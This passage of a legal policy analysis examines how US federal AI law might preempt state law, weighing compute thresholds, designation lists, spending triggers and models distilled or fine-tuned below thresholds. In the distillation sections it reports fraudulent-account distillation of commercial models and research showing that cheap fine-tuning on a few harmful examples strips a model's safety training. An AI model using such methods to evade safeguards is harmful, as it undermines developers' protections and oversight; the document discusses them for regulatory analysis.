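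Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act provides for updates to the compute threshold, but Ansari notes that it has no automatic formula for them. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to move the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and add periodic reviews.

American drafters could borrow this approach, but the threshold matters less in Europe. The AI Act is meant to prevent member states from adding their own restrictions on AI unless the Act allows them, and it imposes basic duties on general-purpose models of nearly every size. A model that the Commission reclassifies therefore moves from one set of European duties to another, not to national law. In the United States, on the narrow view, a developer that rebutted the presumption would no longer need a federal licence but would come under the law of every state that regulates smaller models, so some developers would choose not to rebut it.

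One compromise would use compute to set the boundary with state law and capability to set the federal duties. Any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would be a federal matter, but only those that failed a capability test would need approval before release. States could tell which side of the boundary a model was on from its training compute. A dangerous model below the threshold would remain a state matter until Congress or an agency designated it. Weil and colleagues recommend a similar combination for other reasons, with compute as an initial filter and capability tests as a complement.

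Even a compute threshold depends on honest reporting. Ansari found that the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. If a federal licence displaced state law, some developers would have a reason to overstate their compute, although the usual worry is that they will understate it to avoid regulation.

### Who should move the line

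Congress could keep the decision for itself. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition to replace the 10^26 threshold, but the definition would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). This answers the objection that an agency would be changing the preempted field, because Congress, which has the power to displace state law, would approve each change. But a vote might take several months, and new training runs could make the definition outdated by then.

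A relative threshold would move without a vote. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a much steadier number than under a fixed threshold. But if the largest run quadruples every year, a model that was the largest in the world at its release would lose coverage after about 20 months. State law would apply to it again on the day another company finished a large enough run, and companies often keep the size of their runs secret. This makes a relative threshold a poor way to divide authority between the federal government and the states, though it is an attractive way to choose which models to evaluate.

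If preemption followed designation, a state official could look up a model on a public list and see when federal authority over it began. The designating agency could add a dangerous model even if it was small, and remove an obsolete one even if it was large. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a June 2026 bill, opens with a provision on designating the covered models whose developers must report incidents.

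The list of covered models would have to be public, and it might not be. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the Trump administration had not published its framework for reviewing frontier models before release, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. A state cannot comply with a boundary it is not allowed to see, and a court could hardly enforce one, though secrecy may be tolerable in an arrangement between the federal government and a few companies.

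Designation also gives an agency its most direct control over state law, since adding a company to the list would exempt it from the state laws that the federal statute displaces. An agency can also let the list shrink. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let a council of regulators designate large non-bank companies for stricter federal supervision. The council designated four. MetLife persuaded a court to cancel its designation in 2016, and by late 2018 the council had released the other three. State insurance regulators had kept their authority throughout, so the companies were still regulated. An AI statute that displaced state law upon designation would need to provide for that law to apply again when a designation ended.

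### Counting a company's spending

Some of these difficulties arise because the law applies to individual models, which change constantly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating the companies that build the most advanced systems, with a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development. Their concerns include how a company uses its models internally and secures its research, neither of which depends on a single training run. A spending trigger is also less sensitive to improvements in training methods. A company that learns to train the same model for half the money is likely to spend the savings on a better model and so remain covered.

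A company's status is an attractive basis for preemption because it changes less often than a model's and a regulator can check it from accounts. The field would then be the safety practices of a short list of large companies. It would include their small models, but not the same model from a start-up. The federal licence would displace law (b) for one developer of a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while a state could still enforce it against another. That looks arbitrary if the concern is what the model can do, but it makes more sense if the concern is how a company manages its research.

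Weil and colleagues preferred compute thresholds to company-based ones in April 2025 because compute was more closely related to the risks. Better methods have since weakened that relationship, but they also strengthen an objection to spending triggers. A small team that used efficient methods to build a dangerous model for $100 million would be exempt under a $1 billion spending threshold. Either the states would have to deal with it or a second trigger would have to cover it. One duty in Ball's draft statute begins when a developer's service averages 25 million monthly users in the United States over a year, counting affiliates and substantially similar products together.

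Spending can also fluctuate around a threshold. The FRONTIER Act recalculates a company's 36-month spending total on the first day of every month. Suppose a frontier developer with ample revenue has a total of $1.02 billion on January 1. It spends $30 million that month, and the $60 million it spent in January three years earlier drops out of the total. On February 1 the total is $990 million, so the company is no longer a large frontier developer and no longer has to hire an auditor every year.

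Illinois might not be able to require its own audit instead. The company still has a frontier model, so an audit of how it manages catastrophic risk still falls within section 9, which protects developers in every tier. Unless a court decides that the Illinois audit is not a "new" obligation, the company would not have to be audited at all. A start-up that trained a model using 3 × 10^26 FLOP and had never spent $1 billion would be in this position from the beginning.

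The Under Secretary could widen the gap by using section 3(f) to raise the spending threshold. That would release some companies from federal duties without restoring any state authority, because section 9 does not depend on spending. Raising the compute threshold would instead remove some models from the definition of a frontier model, and states would probably regain much of their authority over them. An official who wanted fewer audits could therefore raise the spending threshold without restoring any of Illinois's authority. Congress could close the gap by barring state audits only where the developer must undergo a federal one.

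## Distilled and modified models that fall below the threshold

Better training methods may take a year or two to reduce the compute needed for a dangerous ability to below 10^26 FLOP. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), can reproduce much of that ability below that level in weeks. Under law (e), a state would require an independent audit of a small student whose teacher needs a federal licence.

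### How distillation works

The developer collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, and sends them to the teacher model, which generates answers, often with its reasoning. The developer filters out bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the final number, and trains the student model to predict the remaining answers token by token. In a more elaborate version, the student generates its own answers and the teacher scores each token.

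A developer with full access to the teacher can use more than its text. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the developer can train the student to match those probabilities by minimising

L = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum covers all tokens. If the teacher gives "rises" 60 percent and "increases" 35 percent, the student learns that both words fit, whereas a line of ordinary text would contain only one of them. Outsiders who use the teacher through a paid service usually see only the text.

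Fine-tuning, pruning and merging all require a copy of an existing model's weights. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights with more training, pruning deletes those that matter least, and merging combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them. Distillation trains one model on the answers of another, so a company can distil a model without access to its weights.

### How little compute it adds

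Suppose the teacher has 4 × 10^11 active parameters and 10^14 training tokens. Training it took 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP by the formula 6ND, so it is a covered model. Training the student, which has 3 × 10^10 parameters, on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens took 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/37 of the threshold.

The student's developer then adds a billion tokens generated by the teacher. Training on them takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^9, or 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP. The teacher uses about two operations per parameter to generate each token, or 8 × 10^20 FLOP in total.

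| What the law counts | Student's total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training on ordinary text | 2.7 × 10^24 | No |
| Also generating the teacher's tokens and training on them | 2.701 × 10^24 | No |
| Also the teacher's original training run | 2.427 × 10^26 | Yes |

Distillation adds about 0.04 percent to the student's total compute. To reach 10^26 operations through distillation, the developer would need about 99 trillion tokens from the teacher, roughly as much text as the teacher was trained on. Counting the compute used to generate training data would therefore make almost no difference. The student becomes a covered model only if the law also counts the compute used to train the teacher.

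A student model of this size is realistic. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. The company put the training cost at $5.6 million, assuming it rented its chips at $2 an hour each.

### What a student keeps

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports an experiment in distilling R1, a reasoning model built on V3, into smaller models. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, and used them to fine-tune models that others had already trained. It tested the fine-tuned models on a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). For comparison, it trained one 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, without a teacher model.

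| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| 32 billion parameters, no teacher | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

The largest student in the table kept 87 to 91 percent of its teacher's scores, but Alibaba had trained its base on about 18 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than V3 used. The 7-billion-parameter student is a fairer test of a low-compute model. It had about a quarter of the teacher's compute and kept 57 to 70 percent of the scores. The student in the example above has about a ninetieth of its teacher's compute, so it would probably lose more.

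A student model can improve substantially from few examples. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 26.7 to 50 percent. Distillation can also take less compute than reinforcement learning. In Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model reached 74.4 percent on the same test after 1,800 hours of chip time with a teacher model scoring its attempts, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours and reached 67.6 percent.

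All these students started from capable base models, so they may already have had some of the abilities they seemed to learn. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that students copied ChatGPT's style well enough to impress human raters but improved little on tasks that their training examples didn't cover. Mathematics and programming are easy to distil because a computer can check the answers. Helping someone make a pathogen depends more on obscure facts and laboratory judgment, so a high mathematics score is poor evidence that a student has acquired either.

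In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge and colleagues at Apple trained many small teacher and student models to measure when distillation was worthwhile. Distillation beat ordinary training, up to a point, if the teacher already existed or would serve many students. If a developer had to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training was usually better. So distillation saves compute mainly because someone has already trained the teacher, and a threshold on the student's own training doesn't count the compute used to train that teacher.

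### The September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February, reporting that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. Training the example student on all of them would take about 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP, still only 0.2 percent of the student's total.

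How much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up is disputed. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), quoted an American official as saying that Washington regards it as the main reason for their progress. Two people who know the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one cause among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

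The R1 experiment fits the second account better. Training on R1's examples improved the 32-billion-parameter model far more than reinforcement learning did, but Alibaba first had to train a good base model, which took chips, data and skilled engineers. The experiment doesn't show how much of the newest Chinese models' ability comes from American ones, and only the companies know exactly what they trained on.

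Congress has so far responded to distillation mainly as a form of theft. In July 2026 the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced a bipartisan bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, to let AI companies share information about distillation attacks by foreign adversaries. The bill might prevent some distilled models from being built, but it does not decide who regulates those that exist. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer would probably not have to report that someone had distilled its model through fraudulent accounts, unless this led to one of the Act's listed critical safety incidents. The list includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, but this kind of distillation does not involve such access.

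If a state tried to fill the gap by auditing only models that Chinese companies had distilled, courts could also strike down the audit for interfering with the president's diplomacy, especially during negotiations over distillation. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe in the Nazi era, because the law interfered with the president's diplomacy over Holocaust claims. This risk would be the same whether or not a model fell below the compute threshold. An audit of every distilled model sold in the state would be much safer from this challenge.

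### Whose compute counts

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the July FRONTIER Act counts compute for "the original training run" and for any later modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a start-up downloads the weights of the teacher, which took 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and fine-tunes them with another 10^21 FLOP, its version seems to be a frontier model. This is because the text counts only later modifications that the developer applies, but does not say that the developer must also have carried out the original run.

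That is the sensible result, because a fine-tuned copy has most of the original's abilities and may have lost its safeguards. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, undid much of its safety training.

It is less clear whether the start-up is a frontier developer, and only frontier developers have duties under the bill. The term covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold. Those words would be redundant if they meant only that the model was a frontier model, so a court might require the entity to have used that much compute itself. California's SB 53 has almost the same counting rule but settles this point by covering a person who "has used, or intends to use" the necessary compute, wording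 that the House bill omits.

If a developer must have used the compute itself to count as a frontier developer, the start-up is not one, even though its version is a frontier model. The bill defines catastrophic risk as risk from a frontier developer's work, so a state could probably audit the start-up. If the developer need not have used the compute itself, both the start-up and a hospital that fine-tunes the same weights for an afternoon must publish a federal report before releasing their versions. The penalty can reach $1 million a day. Congress should specify whether a frontier developer must have used the compute itself.

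The bill also counts compute used for a "substantial modification", which it defines elsewhere as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as publishing its weights. Publishing weights takes no training compute, so the definition doesn't suit a compute count. California's phrase, "material modifications", avoids this problem.

The teacher's compute does not count under either text. A student that starts from random weights has its own original run, and its developer has not modified the teacher. A lawyer might argue that the student's run includes the compute used to produce its training data, but that would add only 8 × 10^20 FLOP.

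California seems to have deliberately accepted this result. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025), the sponsors narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, partly by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust one of the bill's definitions by regulation. California's definition of catastrophic risk, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, also refers to a frontier developer's work on a frontier model, so it doesn't cover a dangerous student model.

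The European Union counts more compute, since a recital in its AI Act includes synthetic data generation in a model's cumulative training compute, along with pre-training and fine-tuning. The example student would still total about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the European threshold of 10^25, because the total includes generating the training data but not training the teacher.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes a provider with its own duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For the teacher model, a third is 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The start-up and the hospital would use far less, so they would not have to file a provider's paperwork. But twenty cents' worth of fine-tuning, also far below that figure, can undo a model's safeguards. An American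 law could use the same fraction to decide who must file reports while treating every fine-tuned copy as a covered model.

This accounting also leaves a gap in any licence required only for release. A company could train the teacher, use it only internally, and sell the student. Under S. 5616 it would not have needed to submit either model for evaluation, because it never deployed the teacher and the student was below the threshold. If the federal field excludes smaller models, a state could still regulate the student. If the field covers all development, no government could regulate how the company made the product the public uses.

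### Emergency orders that follow a model's descendants

Section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act, on the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders, does cover distilled student models. The federally licensed organisation assessing one of the largest developers might prompt an order. The Office of Rep. Trahan summary says that such an organisation must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

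Under section 8(d)(3), the order also applies, unless it provides otherwise, to any model made by modifying the named model's weights, including by fine-tuning, pruning or merging. It also applies to any model developed after service of the order and trained "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Neither rule has a compute threshold, so the example student model could be covered.

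Whether an order covers a student depends on when the student is made and when the order lapses. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on the teacher's developer on March 1. The order doesn't cover a student finished on February 20, but it does cover one that the developer starts and finishes in early April. The provisional order lapses by April 15. If the Secretary replaces it with a final order on April 10, that order lapses on July 9 unless renewed. Once the final order lapses, the April student is no longer subject to section 8, even if it can do everything that worried the Secretary.

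The Secretary cannot reach the February student by naming it directly. The bill preserves the Secretary's power to name a model but does not expand it. The Secretary can issue such an order only for a frontier model, and a student with 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP is not a frontier model.

The meaning of "in substantial part" is also unclear. The billion teacher tokens make up less than a hundredth of one percent of the student's training text, but they may account for most of the student's usefulness, as the 1,000 examples in *s1* suggest. A court that wanted the provision to work would have to consider this effect, which is much harder to measure than volume. It would also have to decide when a model was "developed" if the ordinary training took place before the order and the distillation after it.

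A rival that bought a million of the teacher's answers last year and trains a student only on them would also have a strong argument that the order does not bind it, because it is not acting in concert with the teacher's developer. The student would still meet the definition of a derived model.

Section 8(d)(3) could affect the scope of preemption. A state would argue that Congress deliberately left derived models out of the definition of a frontier model, because it included them for temporary orders. Justice Gorsuch drew a similar inference in *Virginia Uranium* from the special provision for mining on federal land.

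A developer would answer that section 8(d)(3) shows Congress treating a covered model and the models derived from it as one hazard, so a state that audits a student model is regulating part of a federal subject. This argument is weaker, because Congress gave the Secretary a power to be used in emergencies, for limited periods, against certain people. Inferring from that power that states may never regulate any student would be a large step, since many students have teachers that will never be subject to an order.

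Most audits could continue while an order is in force, because an auditor can read a model's training records even if nobody may release the model. If the order also forbids the company from running the student model internally, a state could not require new tests until the order ended, but that would be an ordinary conflict between state and federal law.

### Auditing the student

The four views of the field treat a fine-tuned copy of a covered model differently from a student model trained separately on the covered model's outputs. The state audit in the table covers how the developer built the model and whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe.

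| View of the field | Audit of a fine-tuned copy | Audit of a small student |
|---|---|---|
| Only models above the threshold | Displaced if the original run counts | In force |
| All AI model development | Displaced | Displaced |
| Catastrophic-risk duties on developers | Displaced if the copy's maker is a frontier developer | In force, unless the field includes smaller models |
| Stricter state laws stay in force | In force | In force |

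The second column assumes that the auditor looks only at the student, which may be unrealistic. To judge whether a student learned something dangerous, an auditor would want to know which questions the developer put to the teacher and which answers it discarded. Those records belong to the student's training. But the auditor might also ask for the teacher's test results, or insist that the teacher refuse certain questions before anyone distils it. Either demand would mean the state was regulating a federally licensed model. If the federal law had a preemption clause like the one in *National Meat*, that case would probably defeat the refusal requirement, which is in effect an instruction about how to build the teacher.

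A company that trained both the teacher and the distilled model would be best placed to make this argument, because its records for the two may be hard to separate. If a company distilled someone else's model, the state would have more legal freedom but less to examine, because the company could hand over nothing about the teacher except the answers it received.

Federal law could also require developers to release distilled models. *Position* (2025), a paper on "analog models", proposes requiring any laboratory that releases a frontier model to release a small distilled version too, trained with the same data and objectives, so that outside researchers can study it. If Congress adopted this requirement, a state could not forbid the release of the small model, regardless of its compute. A state audit requirement would be more likely to survive than a ban if the developer could finish the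 audit before the federal deadline.

### Counting by lineage

Congress could close the gap by basing coverage on a model's lineage (the models it descends from). Two states have tried to write such rules. A version of California's SB 1047 on LegiPlex distinguished original covered models from derivatives and required the original's developer to report safety incidents affecting a derivative in its possession. The final bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, treated a fine-tuned copy as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Derivatives under the bill were copies of a model, so a student model trained from scratch on another model's outputs did not count as one.

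New York's legislature went further in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, which treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. Based on DeepSeek's figures for V3, scaled to the example student, its compute would cost about $4.6 million, so even this rule would not have covered it. As chips get cheaper, larger students would also fall below the threshold.

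In the part of LawAI's 2025 comments to California on scope and definitions, Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo suggest that when a rule mainly produces paperwork, regulators can let one report cover several similar models. They add that a rule meant to prevent a particular use or risk may have to cover derivatives and distillations to work. A disclosure duty like law (a) could therefore cover only the teacher model, while a ban on releasing models that help with bioweapons should also cover models distilled from the teacher.

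The first practical problem is proving that a model was derived from a covered one. An investigator can often recognise a fine-tuned copy by comparing its weights with the original's, but a distilled model is trained on the original's outputs, and text carries no reliable mark of who wrote it. The original's developer may have logs of suspicious accounts, and some models leave statistical traces in models trained on their outputs. But a company can also train on a covered model's outputs unintentionally, because the internet contains a lot of AI-written text.

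Regulators also cannot count on finding the computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international limits on AI, concludes that hidden facilities become impractical to find as the compute threshold falls. Satellites reliably spot sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 leading chips, but may miss smaller ones. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported, 1,000 chips could train the example student model in about three months. The distillation step alone would take a single eight-chip server less than a day.

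Employees may therefore be the best source of evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. This omission is more serious under a lineage rule than under one based on a company's own compute.

If federal preemption extended to models distilled from covered models, a company that wanted to avoid a state audit would have to prove that its model was distilled from a covered one. That might mean admitting in court that it had broken OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms of service, and some companies would rather accept the audit.

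The second problem is that adding the teacher's compute to the student's would cover too many models. Suppose a company has the teacher label a billion tokens of email as spam or not, and trains a filter with 100 million parameters on the result. The training takes 6 × 10^17 FLOP. If the law adds the teacher's compute, the filter counts as a model of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP and needs a federal licence, as does any model trained on the filter's own outputs. If the preempted field covers every model above the threshold, states would also lose authority over the safety of thousands of harmless products. Dividing the teacher's compute in proportion to the tokens used avoids this but counts too little. The example student would be assigned less than 0.01 percent of it, or about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and stay far below the threshold.

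Counting compute by lineage therefore makes sense for modified weights, where a copy is easy to recognise and keeps most of the original's abilities, but is a poor rule for distilled models. An agency could instead test a model it suspects was distilled and designate it if it proved dangerous, regardless of which model it was distilled from. Congress would not have to displace state law over distilled models to allow this. It could give the agency power to block a dangerous one and leave the state's audit in force unless the two conflicted. The agency would probably want the audit, since a state inspector may be the first official to look at a model that nobody had to register.
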